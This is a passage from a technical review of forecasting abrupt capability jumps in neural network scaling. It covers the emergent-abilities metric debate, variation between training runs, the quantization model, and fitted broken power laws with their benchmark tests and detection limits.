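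Changing the metric on a fixed task gives better evidence. LaMDA had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the tasks with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) shows that a metric can create a jump in tasks where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted how many images each network rebuilt to within a fixed error, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring an image classifier to get several handwritten characters right in a row had a similar effect. These experiments don't establish that the metric caused the jump in any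 particular language task.

The paper does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. It says that the jumps reported up to then might well be a mirage. It also raises the problem of multiple comparisons: with enough tasks, metrics and model families, some curves will jump by luck. (Its figures of 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families multiply to some 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the total at around a million.)

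### Turns that remain under continuous measures

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues in part that people want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. That is a fair defense of the test, but it does not show whether the network began to learn faster. Wei concedes that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact score will rise, but says he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

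In Wei's reply, the loss for transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet has a large kink that breaks its earlier trend, but the loss for arithmetic is somewhat smoother than the score. On some BIG-Bench tasks, measures that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as strict measures. Wei also replotted the arithmetic results with model size on a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. He accepts that testing many more model sizes might turn a step into a steep slope, but a forecaster with only the results from the flat part of the curve would still not predict the rise.

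Du and colleagues tested this more systematically by plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks. At equal pretraining loss, models of different sizes scored about equally well. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on differing amounts of text, showed the same pattern.

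Du and colleagues found that scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The slope therefore changed at a threshold, as in a sharp left turn, but the scores did not jump.

They repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than that, so it can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This may also explain some of the smooth improvement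 in other Brier score plots.

Pretraining loss usually follows a power law in model size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the loss is $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ for a model with *N* parameters, and a task becomes learnable at loss *η*, the score starts to rise at

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The upstream curve stays straight above its floor while the downstream curve turns. However, the formula locates the turn only if *η* is already known, and Du and colleagues found *η* by observing models as they passed it. The figure of 2.2 also does not apply to models with a different tokenizer or training text, because their losses are on a different scale.

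Even if a threshold appears under continuous measures, it doesn't show what the models learned at that point. Multiple-choice exams test whether a model can answer in the right format as well as whether it knows the subject, and other researchers have traced jumps on MMLU to learning the format. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics benchmarks only by exact match, so those results can't resolve the question.

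There is also evidence of breaks in upstream loss, which does not depend on answer format or exact matching. In Caballero and colleagues' extrapolation tests, BNSL predicted the upstream loss of every machine-translation model better than a power law with a floor did, in one case with about 28 times less error. Its advantage was usually slight for ordinary language models, and the power law did better for the smallest, which had 17 million parameters. These results do not show which way the loss curves bend, and the bends seem to be small for language models.

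Later work has found abrupt changes during training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well models distinguish grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. It measured both accuracy and a continuous margin, the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the two sentences. For most grammatical rules, the two measures rose over the same stretch of training. Models improved on different rules at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly and did not indicate when they would improve on any one rule.

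*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including the length of the words models produce and the range of their vocabulary. These measures describe a model's text rather than its success at a task, so they are weaker evidence for a turn in performance. A broader review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the model's internal workings.

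### Variation between runs

Nearly all the curves in this dispute are based on one training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of runs and found that the random seed alone can determine whether a curve jumps.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, most runs either could handle the longer sums or could not, with few in between. More runs succeeded as the networks grew. A researcher who trained only one network per size might get two failures and then a success, and report a breakthrough. With different seeds, the same experiment could show a steady climb.

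As a simplified example, suppose that failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 90 percent, and that 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of runs succeed at four sizes. The average score rises gradually through 9, 27, 54 and 81 percent, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 percent between the second size and the third. A single run will usually score close to the most common score.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly. The average also jumped when they trained models to turn statements into questions, using sentences that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. When 10 percent of the other training sentences favored the correct rule, average accuracy leapt from near zero to about 80 percent. Some runs had adopted the wrong rule and scored zero, while the rest scored between 80 and 100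 percent. The average jumped because a larger share of runs learned the correct rule, not because a typical run became moderately good at it.

The split also appeared in language models. The researchers replaced parts of the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with random values, then trained each model further with 80 random seeds. The training text combined news with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they failed to give answers in the required form. At 10 percent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent. Above 20 percent, all of them scored about 25 percent or higher. The larger models consistently reached that level when questions made up 10 percent of the text.

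On the addition task, runs still clustered when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any single token of the right answer, which changes smoothly as the model does. On MMLU at the 10 percent mixture, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of the loss (p < 0.001), while the same runs' loss on ordinary training text had one smooth peak. These results are evidence against the view that better metrics always make jumps disappear. However, the MMLU experiment mostly concerned answer format, and randomly replacing a few layers is only a stand-in for retraining a model from scratch.

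The experiments also distinguish the size at which some runs first succeed from the larger size at which most do. A single curve blurs this distinction. No addition network with fewer than three layers could handle the longer sums, nor could any with fewer than two attention heads per layer when depth was held fixed. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.) Successful runs appeared abruptly at these minimum sizes, but they became the majority only at larger ones. Training many small networks and looking for occasional successes would therefore give better early warning than training one network of each size.

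Caballero and colleagues averaged over seeds for four-digit addition. When runs either succeed or fail, this averaging reduces noise, but it also replaces the abrupt curve of a single run with a smoother curve for the probability of success. The smoother curve may be easier to extrapolate, but it forecasts how likely the next run is to succeed, not what it will score. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues even found ranges in which larger networks had lower average accuracy, although the average among successful runs kept rising.

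In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the event that separates those that succeed at a task from those that fail. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some models below 160 million parameters never learned it, but all ten seeds did at each larger size and at 160 million itself. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the moment of learning varied randomly between seeds of the same size.

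In each case the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, several attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to a recognizable pattern, such as attending to the previous token or to the one that needed copying. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later attention patterns of 16 heads on the copy saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the model had evidently already learned most of the other things it needed.

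A jump in probability is weaker evidence of faster improvement than a jump in loss, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a plot of probability. The same paper reports jumps in loss too, on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss plateaued for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network found which inputs one output bit depended on. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that the delay came from searching for the pattern, at least in a one-layer network.

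### Why a smooth curve can contain abrupt skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network can learn single skills abruptly while its overall loss follows a smooth power law, because the smooth curve is a sum of many small steps. The paper assumes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

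Suppose that the *n*th most common skill is needed in a fraction of predictions proportional to *n*^(−*α*), with *α* greater than 1, and that lacking any skill costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the rest, so its loss above the floor is proportional to

$$\sum_{m>n} m^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}$$

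This is a power law with slope *α* − 1. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, the loss follows the same power law in model size.

With *α* = 2, the most common skill accounts for about 61 percent of all uses and the hundredth for 0.006 percent. When the network learns the hundredth skill, its remaining loss falls by about 1 percent. A test that depends only on that skill would go from complete failure to success, while the overall loss curve would show nothing unusual. A test that draws on hundreds of skills would improve smoothly. On this account, upstream loss is unlikely to reveal a turn in one narrow ability, and the answer to the metric dispute depends on the task.

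By the same reasoning, the overall curve can turn if the skill frequencies have a break. If *α* were 1.1 for the common skills and 2 for the rarer ones, the slope of the loss would change from about 0.1 to 1 once the network had learned the common ones. Under this model, the turn can't be forecast from small networks alone, because their loss depends on the total frequency of the skills they lack, not on how that total is divided among them.

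Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on artificial data. For real language models, they used the models' gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust parameters) to group predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill. The frequencies of those groups roughly matched the measured slope, a result they call tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the slope for model size accurately but usually underestimates the slope for training steps. The theory assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. With *α* = 2, that gives a slope of 1 for parameters and only 0.5 for steps. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another and the two slopes are equal, which seems closer to published results. Both models fail when *α* is 1, because they then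 predict no improvement with size.

A separate line of theory explains how the slope could depend on the way a network learns. In the lazy regime, training hardly changes the features a network uses to represent its input and mostly adjusts how it combines them. In the feature-learning regime, the features also adapt to the task. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two regimes in a simplified mathematical model, where a number *β* is small when the network's initial features suit the task badly. For hard tasks, those with *β* below 1, feature learning changes the exponent so that the loss falls faster with scale.

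Feature learning could give networks a steeper scaling exponent, making them improve faster without any change in the metric or a lucky seed. But a network that learned features from the start could still follow a straight line on a log-log plot. The curve would bend only if the network moved from lazy learning to feature learning partway along it.

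## How well do fitted broken power laws predict larger scales?

A formula that can represent a turn may still forecast badly, because constants that fit the small runs well can be wrong for the large ones. Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on scaling curves that other researchers had measured. They fitted it to the smaller runs on each curve and compared its predictions with the held-out larger runs. BNSL predicted the larger runs more accurately than M1 to M4 on most curves. Later tests with other data and fitting procedures have been less favorable.

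### The benchmark

The main test used 92 curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released with M4, all with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. Seventy-two are for image classification. Networks of three designs and two sizes first trained on part of a very large image collection, then classified pictures from four other datasets after seeing 5, 10 or 25 labeled examples of each category. Of the 20 language curves, five show the upstream loss of translation models, five show the upstream loss of ordinary language models, and ten show the errors of a 262-million-parameter model on BIG-Bench tasks such as converting units.

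The score is the root mean squared log error. If *y* is the measured error of a held-out run, *ŷ* the predicted one and *N* the number of held-out runs, then

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log y_i-\log \hat y_i\right)^2}$$

The score measures misses in proportion to the true value, because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A 10 percent miss counts the same whether the true error is 0.5 or 0.005. A score of 0.03 means that predictions typically miss by about 3 percent, and a score of 0.2 means about 20 percent. The fitting procedure adds 1 to every value, so it minimizes a somewhat different quantity.

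The table shows how often each formula predicted best.

| Formula | Image curves | Language curves |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 of 72 (2.78%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| M2 | 3 of 72 (4.17%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| M3 | 7 of 72 (9.72%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| M4 | 10 of 72 (13.89%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| BNSL | 50 of 72 (69.44%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

These shares don't reflect how much each formula won by. On one BIG-Bench task, answering questions from Wikidata with a single example in the prompt, all five formulas missed by less than half a percent, and they differed by less than the stated uncertainty of their scores. M1 tied exactly with M3 on both of the language curves it is counted as winning, so M3 predicted at least as well as any other formula on four language curves.

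BNSL's advantage was large on some curves. For a large residual network (BiT/101/3) classifying ImageNet pictures after 10 examples per category, BNSL's predictions typically missed by about 0.7% (a score of 0.0067), M4's by about 3% (0.0306) and the plain power law's by about 13% (0.127).

BNSL also did much worse than the plain power law in some cases. For MiX/B/16, an MLP mixer, on the Caltech101 dataset with 25 examples per category, BNSL scored 0.193 and the plain power law 0.0828, where lower is better. BNSL reduces to the plain power law when it has no breaks and no floor, so it could have produced the better forecast. The fitting procedure instead produced a curve that fit the small runs but missed the large ones by about 20 percent.

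Rivals beat BNSL mostly on CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, where it predicted best on only 11 and 8 of the 18 curves, respectively. It predicted best on 16 of 18 for Birds 200 and 15 of 18 for ImageNet. On five of the six Caltech101 curves for MLP mixers, it did worse than all four rivals, and those five curves account for about 40 percent of its total error across the 72 image curves. Even so, its average error over all 72 is 0.032, against 0.042 for M4.

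After looking at the plots, Caballero and colleagues suggested that the Caltech101 forecasts failed because the last fitted point is near or before a break, and there are too few points to distinguish a real break from noise. They explained the poor BIG-Bench forecasts the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it with more runs.

### The overfitting objection

A formula with many adjustable constants can fit the noise in its data and fail to predict new data. BNSL can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, but Caballero and colleagues reply that every plot in their paper includes held-out points and that few breaks are usually enough. This answers the simplest version of the objection, because a formula that only fit noise would tend to fail on the larger runs, and BNSL did not fail on most of the benchmark.

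Unless the paper says otherwise, each plot covers the region around a single break, whose location was estimated from the fitted points. The successful predictions of held-out points are therefore mostly extrapolations through a break. A forecaster with runs on the new slope could instead discard the earlier runs and extend a plain power law, but the results tables have no column for that simpler method. Caballero and colleagues point to some curves on which it would be impossible. One of them has only a single fitted point beyond its last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the accurate forecast must have drawn on the earlier points.

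The small number of points is a more serious weakness. Each GPT-3 test fitted the curve to seven points and held out one, from a model more than ten times the size of the largest in the fit. A one-break curve has up to six free constants, so seven points can leave only one spare measurement to reveal a bad fit. A forecast can also easily match a single held-out point by luck. The paper presents these tests as examples where seven points were enough, and says that results on many other GPT-3 tasks vary so much between seeds that a forecaster would need considerably more. The examples show that such forecasts can succeed, but not how often they do.

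Another plot extrapolates a reading-comprehension score as the model's maximum input length grows, but the published data cover only four lengths. At least one is held out, which leaves at most three for fitting. Even if the curve starts flat at a known guessing level, a one-break BNSL still has four free constants (the floor, and the size, location and width of the break). Many different curves therefore fit the points equally well, and the forecast depends on which one the fitting routine finds. By contrast, *RoboJEPA* fitted its one-break curve to 47 saved models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested it on 33 with 4 or 8 billion.

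A break can be modeled with fewer constants. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, the broken power law that best described the effect of adding data has only three: the two slopes and the location where they meet. A power law with a floor has just as many. The broken version omits the floor and fixes the width of the break, so it suits only curves that bend at the assumed rate.

Caballero and colleagues also show forecasts for robotics, molecules, game-playing, speech recognition and many other areas. Most of these plots include no rival formula, so they show that BNSL can extrapolate such curves but not that a simpler formula would have failed. The paper does compare BNSL with M3 on vision transformers trained to make the best use of each compute budget. BNSL scored 0.0088 and M3 scored 0.0147 on one ImageNet test, and they scored 0.0054 and 0.0057 on another. The uncertainty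 on each of the last two scores is about ten times the difference between them.

In their longest and most striking forecast, Caballero and colleagues used figures that OpenAI had published about GPT-4 to predict the model's performance on unseen code from runs that used less than a hundred-thousandth of its compute. They could test the prediction only against GPT-4 itself, and the test was retrospective, since OpenAI had published GPT-4's result before they fitted their curve.

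Caballero and colleagues say that a limitation of their method is that it needs enough measurements. They add that organizations with more compute can collect more measurements, and so may be able to predict performance at larger scales than universities can.

A wider comparison would also check whether the same formula still wins after small changes in the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares a new formula with BNSL, M4 and three others. For each pair of formulas, it redraws the fitting runs at random 200 times, refits both formulas each time and counts how often each one better predicts the held-out runs. A formula that wins 195 times has a real advantage on that dataset, whereas one that wins 110 times may owe its lead to a few runs. The 69 and 75 percent in the BNSL paper come from one fit per curve, so they do not distinguish between these cases.

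### An independent rerun

Lee and colleagues refitted BNSL to the same benchmark in 2025 and got noticeably worse forecasts. Their scores for M4 match the published ones almost exactly, so the difference comes from how the two teams fitted BNSL. The table gives the average score for each group of curves, where lower is better. The third column averages the scores that Caballero and colleagues published for individual curves.

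| Curves | M4 | BNSL, original | BNSL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Birds 200 | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
| Caltech101 | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| All 72 image curves | 0.0415 | 0.0316 | 0.0406 |
| Translation | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| Language modeling | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
| BIG-Bench | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |

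BNSL's average error on images was 24 percent below M4's in the original results and 2 percent below in the rerun. On BIG-Bench, BNSL went from best of the five formulas to worst.

Lee and colleagues obtained BNSL code from its authors and changed it slightly to make the fitting stable. The code did not specify how to choose the number of breaks or which early points to discard, and they report that their requests for clarification went unanswered, so they tried four procedures based on the BNSL paper's description. To choose the number of breaks, they held back either the last tenth of the fitted points or only the final one, each with and without discarding early points. On double descent curves, the average error ranged from 0.038 to 0.099 depending on the procedure. Discarding early points made the image forecasts worse, although the BNSL paper recommends it for some curves.

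This shows that the forecast depends on the fitting procedure as well as the formula. Two competent teams with the same data and equation can make different predictions, and on a new curve nobody knows in advance which procedure will predict better. The original scores may still be correct, since a more careful search might well find better constants.

### Forecasting a range instead of a curve

An ordinary fit produces one curve and no indication of how far to trust it. This matters in an example from Lee and colleagues, where the fitted points are flat. The network may have reached its limit, or it may not have started to improve yet, and a single best-fitting curve can predict only one of these.

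Bayesian methods weigh both possibilities. They start with a prior, a description of which curves are plausible before any measurements, and then give more weight to curves that fit the data. The result is a probability for each possible value at larger scale. The usual way to compute these probabilities is to sample many combinations of constants for a chosen formula, which is slow and works poorly when a change in one constant can offset a change in another.

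Lee and colleagues used a prior-data fitted network instead. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves and trained a small transformer to continue them. Some curves have a single segment, drawn from M3 or M4. Others have one to three breaks, and others fall, rise and fall again as in double descent. All include random noise. In each training example, the transformer receives the points up to a cutoff and assigns probabilities to the values after it. Once trained, it forecasts the rest of a real curve in one pass, without fitting constants or choosing a number of breaks.

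They tested it on the benchmark and on three other collections: 24 curves from small GPT-style models (counted here as language curves), 192 from the training records of published language models, and 16 that show double descent.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL, rerun | Prior-data fitted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| 44 language | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
| 192 published language models | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
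| 16 double descent | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

The network had the lowest average error on all four. BNSL did much better on double descent than M1 to M4, which cannot represent it. On the published language models, BNSL did worst, behind even the plain power law at 0.0732. These data track loss against the number of training tokens, and most are probably close to simple curves, where extra flexibility helps little.

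Even so, training on curves with breaks can improve predictions. When Lee and colleagues added such curves to the training set and changed nothing else, the network's average error fell from 0.038 to 0.032 on images, from 0.032 to 0.027 on the published language models and from 0.071 to 0.051 on double descent. It stayed at 0.015 on the 44 language curves. Training on curves that rise for a while greatly reduced the error on double descent but raised it to 0.019 on the 44 language curves. BNSL's poor results in the rerun therefore seem to come more from the difficulty of fitting its constants than from the idea of a broken power law.

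The team judged the ranges by log-likelihood, which is high when a method gives high probability to the actual result and drops steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. The network scored higher than a Bayesian version of BNSL fitted by sampling on all four collections, with the widest gap on double descent (2.57 against 1.25). On the published language models, an older network built for training curves scored slightly higher than the new one.

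Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual results. A well-calibrated method's 90 percent ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The new network had the smallest calibration error on three of the four collections, but its errors were still substantial. On images, its mean squared error was 0.051, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 23 percentage points between stated and actual coverage. Such ranges are only a rough guide for a developer deciding on an expensive run.

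For sharp left turns, the choice of training examples matters more than the scores. On artificial curves that fall throughout and have breaks, Lee and colleagues always placed the cutoff in the last segment, so the transformer never had to predict a later break. They explain that future breaks are too hard to predict from earlier cutoffs because "almost anything could happen", and that allowing for them would make the ranges uselessly wide. The stated range therefore leaves out the possibility that a falling curve will turn again. Curves that start near random guessing are a partial exception. A single M4 segment can begin with a plateau, and the cutoff may fall on it, so the transformer does learn that some flat curves later drop.

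### Tasks without a steady trend

All of these tests assume that a task's scores follow a regular curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often that is true. They took results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained language models at several scales and tested them on 46 tasks, and plotted each task's score against pretraining loss. After a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiation, the points for 18 of the tasks (39 percent) fell close to a straight line, which is easy to extend.

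The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. Performance got worse with scale in one group and changed direction in another. Scores were too noisy to predict in a third and had no visible trend in a fourth. In the fifth, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, an S-shaped curve fitted better than a line.

The study did not fit BNSL, so the 39 percent does not measure BNSL's success rate. BNSL can represent a reversal or an S-shaped rise, so it might have handled some of the 28. It can't help where the score has no trend, and heavy noise makes its constants harder to estimate. Citing the BNSL paper, Lourie and colleagues say that a break can make small-scale results useless for predicting larger ones, because each part of the curve follows a different rule.

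They also found that the trend depends on choices that seem minor. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers measure their losses on one shared validation text. One of the tests was CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. When the validation text was a corpus called C4, models trained on another corpus, RedPajama, appeared to do better on CoQA than models trained on C4 that had the same loss. The order reversed when the validation text was a collection of computer code.

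The experimental setup can matter just as much. Of the ten tasks shared by Gadre and colleagues' results and a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues, three showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no apparent trend in the second project, but only because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses, so a forecaster who saw just that range would have wrongly concluded that scale made no difference.

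The evidence comes from two projects that may share unknown biases. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement may make these curves more regular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing the metric carefully can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. It also reports that pretraining loss tracks capability well across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers often change their data between a small model and its successor, so a curve fitted to the older models may no longer apply.

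### Varying several quantities at once

A larger model is usually trained on more data and for more steps, and the location of a break in one of these quantities can depend on the others. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (May 2026) extends BNSL to cases where several of them change at once. Three of its four authors, Caballero, Krueger and Rish, also wrote the BNSL paper, so its results are not an independent check.

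The new formula (UNSL) describes a surface instead of a curve, and each break becomes a line or sheet across that surface. Varying one input while holding the others fixed gives an ordinary broken power law. The paper argues that more inputs can only make forecasts more accurate, because knowing an extra variable never increases uncertainty on average. This holds when the true relationship is known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from a limited number of runs, and each added input brings more constants that can be estimated wrongly.

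The main test resembles the earlier one. UNSL predicted the held-out runs best in 14 of 23 image cases (60.87 percent) and 8 of 9 language cases (88.89 percent). The next best formula came first in 21.74 percent of the image cases and 11.11 percent of the language cases. Most of the other formulas are simplified versions of UNSL, labeled A1 to A3. A1 is the most direct extension of BNSL to several inputs, and A2 and A3 each restore more of the full formula. The remaining two are CF, the usual sum of two power laws and a floor, and DC, a version of CF for training on repeated data, and neither was the best predictor in any case. The table shows the scores when model size, dataset size and training steps all varied.

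| Task | DC | A1 | A2 | A3 | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 200 | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet | 0.254 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Language | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

UNSL's lead over DC is very large, but DC comes from work on language models and cannot represent an error rate that starts near random guessing, as few-shot image errors can. UNSL's lead over A3 on Birds 200 is about the size of the stated uncertainty. The language results are clearer evidence. On the runs behind Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, UNSL predicted upstream loss with a score of 0.0038, against 0.0172 for the usual sum of power laws. UNSL also lost some image cases by a wide margin when two quantities varied, such as one MLP mixer on Birds 200, where it scored 0.026 and the much simpler A1 scored 0.014.

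The comparison with A1 to A3 is relevant to the overfitting objection. The paper proves that all four formulas can approximate the same set of surfaces if they have enough breaks, so greater flexibility cannot explain UNSL's better forecasts. UNSL differs from the other three in how it builds in expected behavior, such as a separate limit for each quantity that holds performance back, or harm from training too long on the same examples. Its results suggest that the right restrictions on a formula improve forecasts more than added flexibility does.

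The fitting procedure also improved. It now adds a tiny number, rather than 1, to each value, so low-error runs are weighted properly. It penalizes large exponents, starts from 20 random sets of constants, and chooses the number of breaks by testing on runs that are larger in at least one respect than any run used for fitting.

An appendix examines how many measured points UNSL needs. The task is sparse parity, in which a small network must discover which 4 of 40 input bits determine the answer. The number of fitted points rises from 9 to 900 across a series of plots, and the paper concludes that a small number is enough for accurate extrapolation. It gives no table of errors, so readers can judge the effect only from the plots. The task is also artificial and has unlimited training data. In two other experiments on this task, each point is the average of more than 100 seeds. At that rate,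 nine points would take over 900 training runs. A few points of that quality may be more useful than many noisy ones, but a developer with nine single runs of a language model would have only a few noisy points.

Sparse parity is a demanding test in one respect, because the network shows no visible progress for its first few hundred training steps and then improves. UNSL extrapolated this behavior accurately. However, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* found that, even on noiseless simulated data, extrapolation past a break is accurate only if some of the fitted points lie close enough to the break.

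## How far ahead can a curve fit see a turn?

Caballero and colleagues tested this with their four-digit addition experiment, in which a transformer with one block and two attention heads trained on 144 to 1,008 worked sums. The network processed its whole training set at every step, so runs with the same number of examples could not differ in how those examples were split into batches. Each point required more than 1,000 runs and could take about 2,000 hours of processor time.

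The turn came at about 415 examples, but the forecast was accurate only when the fit included some runs with at least 720. Since the largest training set had 1,008 examples, the successful forecast covered at most a 1.4-fold increase in data, all of it after the turn.

To test whether noise between runs was the obstacle, the team also tried a simulation without any. They computed points exactly on their fitted curve and fitted the formula again to those points, which imitates having infinitely many seeds. The forecast still failed unless the fit included points up to at least 415. Removing the noise lengthened the forecast from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold and let it start at the turn, but no earlier.

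Even this simulation favors the formula, because the simulated curve follows a BNSL exactly. A real network's average curve might follow one only approximately, even when averaged over unlimited random seeds.

### Three limits on predictability

Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions from the experiment:

1. If a curve has a sharp enough break, the largest fitted run must reach a certain size before perfect extrapolation is possible, even with infinitely many seeds.
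2. If a further sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted run, no existing method can extrapolate past it.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted run, the points from before that break are often useless for forecasting.

The last two limits are symmetric because a BNSL curve is as close to its new power law after a break as it is to its old one at the same logarithmic distance before the break. If the break is abrupt, the curve follows the old power law almost exactly at a tenth of the break's scale, so points there show almost nothing of what comes next. By ten times the break's scale, the curve follows the new power law almost exactly, and points from before the break add no information about its slope.

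The second limit makes every forecast from a fitted curve conditional on no further sharp break. Lee and colleagues ran into this limit when they gave their prior-data fitted network only the first falling stretch of a double descent curve, and the network failed to predict the rise.

The three limits don't specify how sharp is "sharp enough" or how far is "far enough", but the formula can give some numbers.

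### The trace a break leaves in advance

Caballero argues that anticipation depends on the sharpness constant *f*, because only a wide break bends the curve long before its center. The figures below illustrate his claim. They are calculations from the formula with invented constants, not experimental results. As in the earlier worked example, the slope rises from 0.1 to 1.0, so *c* is 0.9. The forecaster's largest networks are at one tenth of the scale of the break. The error there, divided by what the old straight line would give, is the break's factor in the BNSL formula:

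$$\left[1+(x/d)^{1/f}\right]^{-cf}$$

With *f* = 1 the error is about 8 percent below the old line, and a single training run can easily miss by that much through chance. If individual runs scatter by 5 percent, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of 5/√*n* percent. A departure of *δ* percent equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

$$n = \left(\frac{2\times 5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

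| Sharpness constant *f* | Departure from the old line | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0125% | about 640,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 part in 100 billion | about 10²⁰ |

The forecaster could see the widest of these breaks coming with two runs. No laboratory could detect the most abrupt one.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because when the true departure equals two standard errors, the measured one will fall below the threshold about half the time. Making detection nearly certain takes about four times as many runs. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old line exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated from smaller networks, whose results are noisy too.

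Suppose the forecaster draws the line through results at one thousandth and one hundredth of the break and extends it to one tenth. Extending the line magnifies errors in the two earlier points, and with *f* = 1 the curve already bends slightly at those points. Detection then takes about 13 runs at each of the three sizes, or 39 in all, instead of two. With *f* = 0.3, it takes nearly 4 million runs at each size.

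Well before the break, the number of runs needed grows as the distance to the break (as a ratio of scales) raised to the power 2/*f*. Starting from one hundredth of the break's scale instead of one tenth multiplies the number by about 100 when *f* is 1, by about 5 million when *f* is 0.3, and by 10²⁰ when *f* is 0.1.

The same formula gives the location of the farthest detectable break, which the next table lists as a multiple of the largest size trained. As before, the forecaster knows the old line and the noise is 5 percent.

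| Runs at the largest size | *f* = 1 | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 280 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 11 | 2.0 |

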